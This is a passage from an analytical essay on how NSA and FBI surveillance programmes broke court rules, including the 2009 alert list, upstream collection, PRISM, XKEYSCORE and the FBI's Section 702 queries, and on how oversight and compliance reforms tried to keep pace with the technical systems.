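The court had the better argument, and another sentence in the 2006 order further weakens the NSA's position. That sentence allowed analysis of the records only under the procedures in the government's application, which never mentioned an alert list. Even if "archived" meant what the NSA's lawyers thought, they needed to tell the court about the tool. In April 2006 the inspector general's office had suggested describing the alert process explicitly in the order, but the operations staff did not do so.

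### A draft that nobody corrected

The NSA had to report regularly on how it was applying the court's rules, which gave it a second chance to expose the mistake. A managing lawyer drafted the first report in August 2006 and seems to have assumed that the alert list worked like a similar one in another NSA programme. He wrote that staff checked each foreign number against the court's standard and left it off the list if it failed.

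On Saturday 12 August he sent the draft to other lawyers and to operations staff, warning that it was not ready and asking them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". The passage left out the unapproved half of the list, but the main operations reviewer thought it was legally correct because that half could not start a trace through the stored phone records. DeLong and Hennessey explain that the lawyers expected the operations staff to catch factual errors, while the operations staff expected the lawyers to know which facts mattered. The Justice Department relied on the NSA, and the judges relied on both of them.

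The government filed the report on 18 August, and an NSA witness vouched for its accuracy at a hearing that day. Later reports reused the description.

Alexander's declaration includes a table of about a dozen people who knew, or may have known, what was on the list before the Justice Department found out. The computer scientists and other technical staff in the table did not receive the reports to the court, so they had no chance to correct them. But three programme managers and two lawyers also in the table were on the distribution list, so at least some of the people who could have spotted the error were sent the reports. Alexander cautioned that someone who received a report had not necessarily read it.

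An overseer could also have caught the mistake by comparing the reported size of the alert list with its actual size, which would have shown that the reports described a different list. The reports put the alert list at 3,980 numbers in August 2006 and 27,090 by November 2008. Those figures came from the "station table", the NSA's record of every number it had tested, and counted the numbers that had passed. Two months later, the real alert list held 17,835 identifiers. The inspector general's staff had caught errors in the warrantless programme in 2005 by comparing two lists, but this time the operations staff had told them that every number on the alert list was approved, and they concentrated on searches of the stored records instead.

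Justice Department lawyers attended at least eight oversight sessions on the phone records before anyone raised the problem. On 9 January 2009 they asked how the alert list worked, and an NSA official explained it. They emailed the NSA the same day to check that they had understood, received confirmation on 14 January, and notified the court the next day.

Alexander told the court that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture, and that this had probably contributed to the false description. This explains the original error less well than it first appears to, because several people knew that the list contained unapproved numbers, and they didn't need to understand the whole system to know it.

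His admission helps explain what went wrong during the repairs. The NSA first tried to filter out alerts from unapproved numbers and build a new list. Between 20 and 24 January, it mistakenly loaded about 27,000 numbers from the station table. About 600 of them were American numbers that staff had marked as approved without the legal review the order required. The NSA then shut down the whole alert process.

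### The court takes over the searches

Walton had other violations to consider when he ruled on 2 March 2009. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the phone records "without being aware they were doing so", using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had tested. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software so that they had to deliberately switch on access to the records. Two analysts still made 280 more improper searches between December 2008 and January 2009.

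In February the NSA discovered that a second tool had been searching the records improperly since May 2006. An analyst entered a phone number, and the tool reported how many contacts the number had, how many calls it had made, and the dates of the first and last calls. The tool combined results from the phone records with results from foreign collection, so an analyst could not tell that the court's rules applied. Some users did not have permission to search the phone records.

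Walton concluded that the rules protecting Americans had been broken so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". He also wrote that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with enough certainty whether the agency was complying. This was a serious problem because, as he acknowledged, the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor such a large programme. He was no longer confident that the government was doing its utmost to follow the court's orders.

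He let the NSA keep collecting the records but took away its power to decide which numbers to search. The government had to ask the court's permission to search each one. If it needed immediate access because of an imminent threat to someone's life, it could search first and explain to the court by five o'clock on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the records to check the data and test repairs.

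Walton also questioned what the programme had achieved. The government had cited three new preliminary FBI investigations that followed tips from the records, but he wrote that merely opening a preliminary investigation did not seem "particularly significant". He told officials to justify the programme under oath when they reported back.

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall later argued that the agencies didn't need to collect everyone's records, because the court had been able to handle individual requests. Their statement appears in emptywheel's *Shorter NSA*, a 2013 blog post that went through the documents page by page. But in 2009 the NSA was still collecting everyone's records, and the court was only approving searches of them. That experience is good evidence that judges could review the searches, but weaker evidence that the NSA didn't need to hold the records itself.

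### The end-to-end review

Alexander had ordered engineers, lawyers and operations staff to trace the records from their arrival at the NSA to the reports that left it. They drew a diagram of the whole system and listed the requirements in the court's documents so they could check each part against them. The NSA (2009) finished its report on 25 June. The review covered 8 major components, 248 sub-components and 93 requirements, and identified 9 new areas of concern.

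One of them involved a database that analysts used to look up individual calls. The NSA's compliance office had never audited the database because the office didn't know it existed. The database logged searches, and sample audits found no improper ones, but it was outside the main system and lacked the newest technical protections.

About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had accounts on an NSA database containing results from the phone records, from which staff had not yet removed Americans' details. The arrangement predated the court's first order, and nobody changed it when the order took effect. In 2008 the NSA disabled the button that led outside analysts to the results, but anyone who had kept the web address could still reach them. The NSA closed the outside analysts' accounts in June 2009.

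About 20 NSA analysts could search the records, while more than 1,000 people at the agency worked on counterterrorism. The approved analysts routinely shared their results with the others. The NSA believed the court's orders allowed this, and it had a good reason to share the results, since a specialist on a terrorist group may recognise a number that means nothing to the analyst who searched for it. But the NSA didn't tell the court about the practice until May 2009.

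The main technical repair was software that rejected any search starting from an unapproved number. Unlike training, it did not depend on analysts knowing which records they were searching. But it also blocked some technicians who needed to use unapproved numbers to test whether the system was reading the phone companies' files correctly, so the NSA had to design an exemption for them.

The NSA attributed the violations to a "basic lack of shared understanding" among operations staff, engineers, lawyers and overseers. It also acknowledged that its oversight had focused mainly on how analysts used the data. This explains why, according to the same report, the Justice Department had never found a faulty decision to approve a number in three years of spot checks. The department was checking whether analysts had good reasons for the numbers they submitted for approval, and those checks could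 not reveal that thousands of other numbers had skipped the process.

In September 2009 the court let the NSA approve searches itself again, according to ODNI's *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which collects court records, reports that the NSA told the judges about several more cases of mishandled data that same month. Another of the Clearinghouse's case histories records that in November Walton found the NSA's reports on its searches still lacked enough detail.

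### Complexity, habit or deception

When the government declassified many of these documents in 2013, ODNI (2013) blamed gaps in technical understanding between different parts of the NSA. PBS NewsHour's *Declassified documents go public, detail domestic spying 'incidents'* (2013) reported that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said the documents demonstrated the "extraordinary measures" the government had taken to find and correct mistakes. Techdirt's *James Clapper Pretends It Was Just Good Idea* (2013) treated the same explanation as a confession that the programme was a mess, and accused the NSA of lying to the court.

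There is little evidence that the NSA lied deliberately. The operations staff put the alert process in writing and showed it to the lawyers. The lawyer who drafted the report asked his colleagues to correct it, and when the Justice Department finally asked about the list, the NSA answered candidly. emptywheel complains that Alexander never asked the lawyers why they had given the court an inaccurate description. His declaration does rely heavily on phrases such as "it appears", but he also wrote that the NSA had spoken to the relevant staff.

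Complexity isn't a sufficient explanation either, and Walton suggested a more damaging one. Alexander had noted that the NSA could lawfully collect the calls of the unapproved numbers under its other powers, so it was not surprising that its lawyers had accepted those numbers on the list. If so, Walton wrote, the root of the problem was the NSA's decision to treat Americans' phone records like any other collection.

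The review supports him. The alert list and the outside analysts' accounts both predated the court's order, and the 600 American numbers came from tips the NSA sent out in the 17 months before it. The agency seems to have kept its old habits and tools and fitted the new rules around them, as emptywheel also suspected. This could have happened without anyone intending to deceive the court, but it was more than a misunderstanding about one word.

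The NSA's claim to have reported itself is only partly right. Executive branch officials found the problem and disclosed it promptly, without a judge or journalist forcing them to. But it was Justice Department officials who recognised the problem, as soon as someone described the alert list to them accurately.

### The new compliance system

As part of the first reforms, the Department of Justice promised in its February 2009 filing that the NSA's lawyers would consult it on every significant interpretation of the phone-records orders, in advance where practicable. The NSA's lawyers also had to give the department their procedures and training materials. Lawyers from both agencies had to approve any new automated search process before the NSA began using it, a requirement that would have covered the alert list in 2006.

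The NSA then appointed a director of compliance with direct access to its leaders, and Congress required the post in the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2010. The agency already had nearly 90 compliance staff, about three times as many as in 2006, but they had focused more on people than on systems. DeLong and Hennessey compare the new director to a coach who helps people follow rules that others write and enforce.

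Their example is an order to delete data after two years. An engineer has to know whether the order covers backup copies, when the two years begin, and whether the data must be erased completely or only hidden from analysts. A lawyer may not realise that the engineer needs to make these choices, which the engineer may not recognise as legal questions.

Officials from the NSA, the Justice Department and ODNI developed a procedure called Verification of Accuracy for documents that go to the court. It involves NSA staff who know the facts, both when lawyers draft a document and when they review it. If the procedure had been in place for the 2006 report, the computer scientists who ran the list would probably have seen the sentence about unapproved numbers. A new technology compliance office was meant to keep engineers involved as systems changed, because a software update can make an accurate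 description false.

The procedure still depends on lawyers choosing the right reviewers, and on those reviewers noticing when something important is missing. DeLong and Hennessey doubt that including technical staff in 2006 would have exposed the legal mistake, though they think those staff might have asked for more detail about the list. Because DeLong and Hennessey helped to build or defend this system, their view that it has brought "untold dividends" needs testing against later events.

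### The 2011 upstream opinion

Under Section 702, telecommunications companies help the NSA collect some internet traffic "upstream", from the cables and switches that carry it. In May 2011 the government told the FISC that this collection did not work as the court had understood. The equipment captured whole "transactions", each of which could contain many messages. If a webmail service sent someone's inbox across the network as a single bundle and one message in it mentioned a target's email address, the NSA could receive the whole bundle.

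Some of those messages came from Americans who had no connection to the target, and some had never left the country. The NSA manually examined a random sample of about 50,000 transactions to estimate how many such messages it was collecting. From the results, Judge John Bates calculated that the agency could be acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year.

On 3 October 2011 he ruled that the NSA's rules for handling these bundles violated the law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. In a footnote he wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection programme. The first concerned the phone records, and the second concerned the bulk collection of internet metadata, in which the NSA had gathered kinds of data the court had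 not authorised.

The NSA agreed to separate the riskiest bundles from its other data, restrict access to them and delete upstream data after two years instead of five. Bates approved the new rules on 30 November. The NSA later deleted the upstream data it had collected before the change. ODNI eventually released Bates's three opinions on the matter with *DNI Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 702*.

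DeLong and Hennessey argue that an agency with a new compliance programme should expect to uncover more errors at first, because people have started looking for them. This fits the upstream case reasonably well, since the false description dated from before the reforms and the government disclosed the problem itself. The reforms may have helped to find the error, but the disclosure came about two years after the NSA had finished its review of the phone records. In the meantime, judges had continued to approve upstream collection without knowing what it captured.

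### The 2018 deletion

In 2015 Congress replaced the bulk collection with a narrower system, in which private phone companies owned part of the mechanism that the NSA had failed to understand in 2009. The companies kept the records, and the NSA sent them numbers that the court had approved. The companies then returned the records of each number's contacts and of those people's contacts.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the new system, going back to 2015. It had received more than 500 million in 2017 alone. Analysts had noticed irregularities several months earlier, and the NSA found that companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. Its general counsel told the New York Times that some of the data was wrong, and that the NSA had unknowingly used wrong numbers to request more records, from people with no connection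 to a suspect. The NSA deleted all the records because it couldn't separate the good ones from the bad.

The NSA handled this problem better than the one in January 2009, when it tried to repair the alert list while the list was still running and loaded the wrong numbers. This time it gave up data it wanted and announced the problem publicly. But the fault was inside a phone company's system, which NSA engineers could not see directly, so careful checking of the agency's statements to the court could not reveal it. The agency said in June 2018 that the cause had been fixed. Documents that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained in 2019 show that the NSA received more unauthorised records in October 2018, and it stopped using the programme in early 2019.

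## What the PRISM-era disclosures showed and changed

The phone-records orders were still secret on 5 June 2013, when the Guardian published one. The paper's source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied a large number of classified files. The next day the Guardian and the Washington Post reported on PRISM, the NSA's main way of getting emails and other messages from American internet companies under Section 702. Both papers had slides used to teach analysts what PRISM could give them, and both misunderstood how it worked.

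### From an email address to a search

PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) gives the fullest official account of PRISM. The board explains the process with an invented foreigner, John Target, who has an email account at an invented American company.

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the company a directive, a written order to help with collection. The company can challenge it in the FISC. The NSA then learns that Target uses his account in connection with terrorism. Its staff can "task" his address (put it forward for collection) only if they conclude that he is a foreigner outside the United States and that his messages are likely to contain a kind of intelligence the court has approved for collection. They may task an email address or a phone number, but not a person's name or a keyword such as "bomb".

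The FBI sends the address to the company on the NSA's behalf, and the company has to hand over messages to or from that address until the NSA withdraws the request. Before analysts see anything, government technicians check that the company has sent only what the government asked for. The NSA receives all the messages and can pass copies to the CIA and the FBI. Each agency keeps what it receives in its own systems, where trained staff can search it under that agency's rules. If an American has written to Target, her message is in those systems, and an agent who searches for her name may find it.

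In mid-2011 PRISM supplied 91% of the internet communications that the NSA collected under Section 702, and upstream collection supplied the rest.

### "Directly from the servers"

The slides came from a 41-page training presentation dated April 2013. One slide advised analysts to use both Upstream, which took data from fibre cables as it flowed past, and PRISM, which it described as "collection directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Other slides listed the types of data available, such as email, video and stored files, and the date each company joined.

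This is capability knowledge. An analyst choosing between the two sources needs to know that one provides messages from users' accounts at a company and the other provides traffic in transit. She fills in the same request whether the NSA logs in to the company's server or the company copies out the messages and sends them, so whoever made the slide had no reason to be precise about how the NSA gets them.

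The Guardian reported that the NSA had "direct access" to the companies' systems. The Post reported that the NSA and the FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers". The companies denied these reports, and Google later said that it usually delivered data by secure file transfer or by hand. The Post soon revised its story and suggested that the NSA author's wording might have been imprecise.

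With free access to the servers, the NSA could look through anyone's account without the company knowing. As PCLOB describes it, each request names a specific address, and the company receives the request and hands over the messages, so it can see how many accounts the government wants and can object in court. The surveillance is still large in scale, since the government estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013. The reporters were right about the companies, the types of data and the absence of individual warrants, but wrong about who picks out the messages.

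PCLOB's account doesn't describe the equipment that carries messages from a company to the government. Later in June 2013 the Post reported, citing more slides, that the FBI used government equipment on company property. If so, the companies' denials were also less informative than they sounded, because a company can have a government machine on its premises without giving the NSA free access to its servers.

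Outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the slides or the denials were accurate. In April 2014, EFF (2014), a digital rights group, was still asking PCLOB to get the "technical aspects, procedures, and processes" of PRISM disclosed. The board could answer much of this because its members and staff had been briefed on the technical details and could ask follow-up questions. It also asked the agencies to declassify more facts for its report, and they released many.

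Journalists working from a few slides are in a weaker position than official overseers, so their error doesn't prove that overseers would make the same one. But the judges who relied on the NSA's description of its alert list until 2009 also accepted a plausible account of a system they couldn't inspect.

### What members of Congress could read before 2013

Members of Congress outside the intelligence committees could learn about the bulk collection of phone records mainly through a classified Justice Department paper. The department sent the committees a five-page version for other members to read in December 2009, when Section 215 was about to expire, and an updated version in February 2011. Members had to read the paper in a secure room and could not discuss it with constituents or with staff who lacked clearance.

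The paper disclosed the most important fact, that the NSA was collecting the records in bulk. It also mentioned the 2009 violations, which it described as technical problems and human errors without bad faith. A member who read it carefully would have known that the programme existed, roughly how large it was and that it had broken the court's rules. At five pages, the paper was too short to show how the system worked or whether the repairs had fixed it.

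The Senate Intelligence Committee told all senators about the 2011 paper, but the House committee did not tell the full House that members could read it. The House committee's leaders later pointed to classified briefings that members could have attended. Still, representatives first elected in November 2010 voted on renewing Section 215 in 2011 without being invited to read the paper written for that vote.

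Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, knew about the collection but could not reveal it. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and when Wyden pressed him, he said "Not wittingly."

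The answer was false. Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct the answer afterwards, but he did not correct it publicly until after Snowden's disclosures. He first told NBC that he had answered in the "least untruthful" manner he could. He then wrote to the committee that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" because he was thinking of Section 702 and had forgotten about Section 215. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that he had the secret in mind when he answered.

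Clapper could not have confirmed the programme in open session, but he could have declined to answer. Wyden could not contradict him without disclosing classified information, and members who had never read the paper had no reason to doubt him.

### XKEYSCORE and the review that finished in 2020

Snowden's files also described XKEYSCORE, the tool that NSA analysts use to search much of what the agency collects. A lot of this material is collected abroad under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The FISC does not supervise that collection.

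*XKS Intro*, a set of NSA slides published by The Intercept, shows the basic design. Small programs called plug-ins extract details from intercepted internet sessions and index them in tables, which analysts search. According to The Guardian, the indexed details included every email address and phone number seen in a session, along with usernames and chat contacts. Training material advised analysts to narrow their searches with these details first, because searching the full content returned too many results.

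The servers at the collection sites held everything they captured for a limited time. Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee (2015), in *XKEYSCORE*, report that in 2009 the sites kept content for three to five days and metadata for 30 to 45 days. Because much web activity is anonymous, the NSA's slides show that it also encouraged analysts to start without a suspect's address, by looking for unusual traffic and working back to a person.

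The public therefore knew a fair amount about XKEYSCORE when PCLOB began to review it. Board members received briefings from May 2015 to November 2016. The board then went without a quorum and resumed the review in early 2019 with more briefings and demonstrations. It approved a classified report in December 2020 and sent it to Congress and the executive branch in March 2021. The Markup's *Raising the Alarm (Again) on NSA Domestic Spying* (2021) found only three paragraphs about the review in the board's public report on Executive Order 12333. When the government released a redacted version of the classified report three years later, Savage (2024), in *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study*, found nothing newsworthy in the unredacted text.

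The most informative public document is the dissent by Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member and the only one of the five to vote against the report. He published a declassified version in June 2021. He compared the board's work to a "book report" and criticised it for ignoring how the NSA's algorithms make decisions, tag data and weigh different kinds of data. In the passage that The Markup quotes, he wrote that "competent overseers" had to deal with such questions, including the problem of AI "black boxes". His concern applied to existing practice, since the NSA was already using machine learning on phone records in Pakistan in a project called SKYNET.

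LeBlanc's second complaint was about the NSA's legal analysis of XKEYSCORE. The board had asked for any such analysis and received a 13-page memo from January 2016, years after the tool went into use. The memo relied on decades-old Supreme Court cases, and the NSA had not updated it. FedScoop's *NSA not sharing information on controversial surveillance system, whistleblower alleges* includes the NSA's reply that it had carried out appropriate legal reviews. The agency told the board that the memo drew on analyses from before the system's launch, but it did not produce them. The board therefore could not check their quality, and LeBlanc can't show that they never existed.

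He also objected that the board learned in November 2020 about violations from the previous year and approved the report without asking for specific information about them. emptywheel's *The Republican PCLOB Cover-Up of NSA’s XKEYSCORE Use* quotes Washington Post reporting that there were hundreds of incidents in 2019, most of which the NSA deemed "questionable intelligence activities". The official definition covers anything there is reason to believe was unlawful or against the rules, so the label is a good reason to ask what happened but doesn't prove that the searches were illegal.

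The board did not test the tool's value either. According to the Guardian, the NSA credited XKEYSCORE in its documents with the capture of 300 terrorists by 2008. LeBlanc wanted an assessment that weighed lives saved and attacks prevented against the number of people affected. He and another member, the computer scientist Ed Felten, also proposed tagging data about Americans so that the NSA could recognise and suppress it. The majority rejected the proposal, but the NSA did adopt a recommendation on privacy training for analysts.

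emptywheel suspects that the board's Republican chairman, Adam Klein, deliberately protected the NSA by rushing the vote before his side lost its majority. The timing does look hurried, since members were still discussing revisions when they voted and one member's term was about to end. But Felten also voted for the report, which makes a partisan cover-up less likely. Because of the redactions, nobody outside can tell whether the board neglected the algorithms as completely as LeBlanc claimed. If he was right, the cause was different from the one in earlier cases. The board had clearance, demonstrations and five years, and it failed to ask about the mechanism.

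### The CIA's bulk data

Another PCLOB review exposed a gap in what Congress knew. In February 2022 the CIA released parts of the board's work on two CIA counterterrorism activities under Executive Order 12333. The first involved financial data about the Islamic State, according to PCLOB's *Oversight Reports*. The second was a bulk collection programme whose subject is still secret.

Wyden and Heinrich (2021), both members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had written about the second programme to the heads of the CIA and ODNI. In their letter, which the CIA declassified with redactions, they said the CIA had kept the "nature and full extent" of its collection even from their committee until PCLOB's findings arrived in March 2021. They pointed out that Congress had spent years limiting the bulk collection of Americans' records under surveillance law while the CIA ran its own programme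 outside that law.

The agency disagreed, maintaining in *Potential Questions and Answers*, a document it prepared for the release, that it kept Congress "fully and currently apprised" of its activities, including this one. An anonymous intelligence official told the New York Times that the committee already knew about the collection, and suggested that the new information concerned the tools for storing and searching the data. These accounts are compatible, because the CIA could have told senators that it collected a certain kind of data without explaining how much of it concerned Americans or what analysts could do with it. Senators could then reasonably say that they hadn't known the programme's full extent.

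The public learned much less. The CIA declassified only the senators' letter and redacted recommendations by PCLOB's staff on this programme (Fortune, 2022). It withheld the rest to protect "sensitive tradecraft methods and operational sources", according to The Hill. The staff recommended that analysts write down their reasons for any search about an American, which suggests that the CIA had not required this. The public still doesn't know what the analysts were searching.

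### Which reforms explained the systems

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, also required the government to review significant FISC opinions for release and publish as much of them as practicable. Officials had begun releasing some in 2013, after the leaks. In 2024 Congress set a deadline of 180 days for each review, and the government released the court's March 2025 opinion on Section 702 after 178 days.

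These opinions are mostly legal text, and judges explain a system only when their decision depends on how it works, as Judge Bates did in his 2011 ruling on upstream collection. PCLOB drew heavily on that ruling for its public account of upstream, including the explanation that filters meant to exclude domestic messages sometimes failed because an email between two Americans may travel through a foreign server. An opinion from January 2025 is less helpful. The judge refused an FBI request because the government hadn't shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or facility the FBI wanted to monitor. ODNI describes the method only as "a classified surveillance technique", so the public doesn't know what the FBI wanted to do.

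Opinions can also leave out rules that the agencies follow. PCLOB found that the government sometimes explained its interpretation of a procedure in letters to the FISC, and that the judges did not always include that interpretation in their opinions. Someone applying the procedure years later might not know about it.

ODNI began publishing annual statistics in 2014, and Congress has since made many of them compulsory. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, almost four times the 2013 figure. ODNI carefully explains how it produces these counts, but warns that it often can't disclose why they changed. It did explain one increase. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 US-person identities to other agencies that had asked for names hidden in its reports, nearly twice as many as the year before. The increase came from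 a single report about foreign hackers trying to get into critical American infrastructure. Without that explanation, an overseer might have suspected widespread snooping.

PCLOB can investigate the reasons behind such figures if it has enough members. Its 2026 report on Section 702 found that the FBI's US-person queries had fallen steeply and that the bureau's compliance was high. The board had only one member by then, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) noted. President Trump had removed other members, including LeBlanc, who told State of the Net, a technology policy conference, that he had received an email asking him to resign or be dismissed within 48 hours.

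The NSA disclosed more than counts and legal text about the narrower phone-records system that replaced bulk collection in 2015. PCLOB reports that the agency published a detailed description of the system's technical architecture soon after the system began operating. The description showed overseers and the public how the system worked, but it could not reveal the faults in the phone companies' systems that led the NSA to delete records in 2018.

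The USA FREEDOM Act also gave the FISC outside advisers (amici curiae), who can challenge the government's arguments or provide technical expertise. The court normally has to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 case involving three advisers. The FBI kept records of its search terms without marking which ones concerned Americans, so an auditor could not easily pick out the searches that mattered most. The court ruled that this broke the law. It also adopted the advisers' proposal that FBI staff write down why they expected a US-person search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime before they opened the messages it returned. The government appealed and lost on the record-keeping, but the appeal court did not rule on whether the law required written reasons.

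Written reasons let an auditor check why someone searched, but they don't explain how the search tool works. The advisers also raised a question about the mechanism, arguing that a new legal limit on collecting messages that merely mention a target's address should cover every form of Section 702 collection, and that Congress might not have known what kinds of information the agencies were acquiring. The NSA had stopped gathering such messages through upstream collection after admitting that its analysts had broken the rules for searching upstream data more often than it had previously reported. The court agreed about the limit's scope and ordered the government to provide more information about certain types of collection.

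Of these reforms, the use of advisers came closest to giving overseers continuing access to knowledge of how a system works, because advisers can prompt a judge to demand facts that the government has not volunteered. But they depend on the government's answers and cannot inspect a system themselves. The 2024 law also lets certain members of Congress and their staff attend FISC proceedings, but attendance does not guarantee an accurate account. At the August 2006 hearing, an NSA witness vouched for the false description of the alert list.

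## How search screens hid what a tool was doing

The NSA misdescribed its alert list because the people who wrote to the court misunderstood a process that ran in the background. FBI agents had a similar problem with a search screen they used every day. Settings that an agent might never have noticed determined which data the system searched and whether it kept a record.

### Section 702 data by default

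Suppose an FBI agent named Ortiz is vetting a man who has offered to become an informant. She types his phone number into a system that searches many collections at once, including ordinary case files and raw messages collected under Section 702. Until 2021, PCLOB explains, such a search covered the Section 702 messages unless the agent opted out. The FBI chose this default so that agents would be less likely to miss relevant information.

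Ortiz was supposed to opt out if her search did not meet the standard for Section 702 data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives the current version. She must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make her search reasonably likely to find some, and word the search so that it doesn't retrieve much unrelated material. A routine check on a would-be informant would usually fail because she has no facts connecting him to a foreign power. If she forgot about the setting, she broke the rules without meaning to look at intercepted messages. PCLOB found that many FBI staff searched the data inadvertently in this way.

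Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an online encyclopedia article. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists some of the people whose messages the FBI has improperly searched for over the years, including protesters from across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

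The default explains the accidental searches, but some of the worst ones were deliberate. The analyst who searched for the donors said that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department later decided that only eight of the search terms were tied closely enough to foreign influence to justify the search. A better screen might have made that analyst pause, but the main error was the analyst's judgement.

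These searches could reach only part of the Section 702 collection. The FBI receives raw messages only from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets.

### The 2021 changes

In the summer of 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so that agents now have to opt in to search Section 702 data. The bureau's US-person queries fell by 93%, from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second.

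Most of that drop probably had little to do with the new default. A footnote in PCLOB's report attributes almost all of the first figure to one user, who ran several enormous searches for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. When the board asked how the change had affected searches about foreigners, the FBI couldn't answer because it had shut down a critical system and lost the staff it needed to reconstruct the figures.

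The user had run those searches as batch jobs, which apply one written reason to many search terms. If soldiers find a terrorist's phone with fifty numbers in it, an analyst can check all fifty at once, but each number still has to meet the standard. If two fail, auditors count all fifty searches as violations. From 2019 to 2021 the Justice Department found tens of thousands of improper searches that came from batches.

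In June 2021 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 terms or more, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to all batches. Auditors have since found only a few improper batch searches, generally caused by misunderstandings between the lawyer and the user about what the search would cover. Searches run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025, so the improvement did not come from agents abandoning the tool.

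The FBI also started asking for a written reason for each US-person query. At first, agents could write it after running the search but before reading any messages, and they didn't need one to look at metadata. Since September 2023, they have had to write it before they search.

In April 2024 Congress put most of these rules into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each of the FBI's US-person queries in advance, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

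### Compliance before and after

An internal FBI audit released in 2023 found 82% compliance before the 2021 changes and 96% after them. The Justice Department's reviews, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court summarises in its opinions, found lower error rates for the later years.

| Date of the court's opinion | Searches reviewed | Share that failed the query standard |
|---|---|---|
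| April 2023 | Samples from field offices | 1.8% |
| April 2024 | Samples from field offices | 4.2% |
| September 2024 | Samples from field offices | 1.1% |
| March 2025 | 19,364 searches from 17 field divisions | 0.9% |
| March 2025 | 4,732 searches that FBI staff had marked as US-person or presumed US-person queries | 0.7% |

The samples are too uneven to show a reliable trend from one year to the next. In one division, 46 of 396 searches failed in the spring of 2024, while several others had one failure or none. PCLOB also reports that the FBI's error rate over six months was 5.29%, largely because of a single analyst's misunderstanding. Without that analyst, it would have been 1.61%.

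PCLOB therefore prefers the figure from the new audits, which cover every US-person query that the FBI identifies. In the first year after the 2024 law, 98.66% of these queries followed all the rules and 99.3% met the query standard. The audits provide much better evidence than a sample of field offices, but they depend on the FBI correctly identifying which searches to include.

### Labels and automatic marks

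FBI staff record whether each search term belongs to an American. If Ortiz labels an American's email address as foreign, the audit of US-person queries won't cover her search, although the FBI and the Justice Department still check samples of other searches. The court found that about 2.3% of these labels were wrong in the reviews it discussed in April 2024, and 7.5% in the reviews from September 2024, when one field office made a disproportionate share of the errors. A government report in December 2024 listed 2,275 US-person queries and 56 searches that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. The judge wrote that the FBI still needed to improve these records.

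In some cases, software attached the wrong label. An alert in one FBI system automatically marked emails and chats as empty to help staff manage their work. An email with no text in its body still has addresses in its header, so some of these items did contain Section 702 information. The FBI's deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed by a person and keep it beyond the usual limit of about five years. The FBI turned off the alert in October 2024 but couldn't tell which marks the alert had made. The court thought the harm to privacy was probably small.

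A coding error had a larger effect. After a software update in November 2020, the same system stopped automatically deleting emails and chats that had no attachments. As a result, the FBI improperly kept about 72 million items, some from Section 702 and some from other surveillance. An agent running a search would have seen no obvious sign of either fault.

The court also questioned an NSA system that could automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was already targeting under Executive Order 12333. The system could run these searches without anyone confirming that each one met the Section 702 standard. The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the surveillance law does. The government argued that other policies kept the NSA within the narrower definition in practice. The judge did not think the evidence fully supported this and asked for more.

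### The participants filter

Suppose Ortiz moves to a counterintelligence case and, with good reason, searches on a foreign target's email address. She gets 4,000 messages. A menu lists the people in them and how often each one appears. She picks an American professor, and the screen displays only the 60 messages that involve him.

An FBI system had offered this "participants filter" since 2014. The bureau did not count using it as a new search, so the system never required Ortiz to give a reason or get a supervisor's approval, and it was not set up to record that she had selected the professor.

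Whether this was a mistake depended on how the software worked. The agencies' rules define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Section 702 information. In a spreadsheet, a filter hides rows already on the screen, but when Ortiz chose a name in the FBI's system, the software ran another search, using the professor's account as the search term. She would have seen a shorter list in either case, so she could not have known from her capability knowledge whether she had just made a US-person query.

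Justice Department officials noticed the issue in August 2024 while reviewing a field office, four months after the new law tightened the rules. The FISC ordered the government to report on it the following month. In February 2025 the department decided that using the filter was a query and told the FBI to turn it off, which the bureau did that month. The FBI later rebuilt the filter to record each use as a query and display the standard prompts, and turned it back on in 2025 with the department's agreement.

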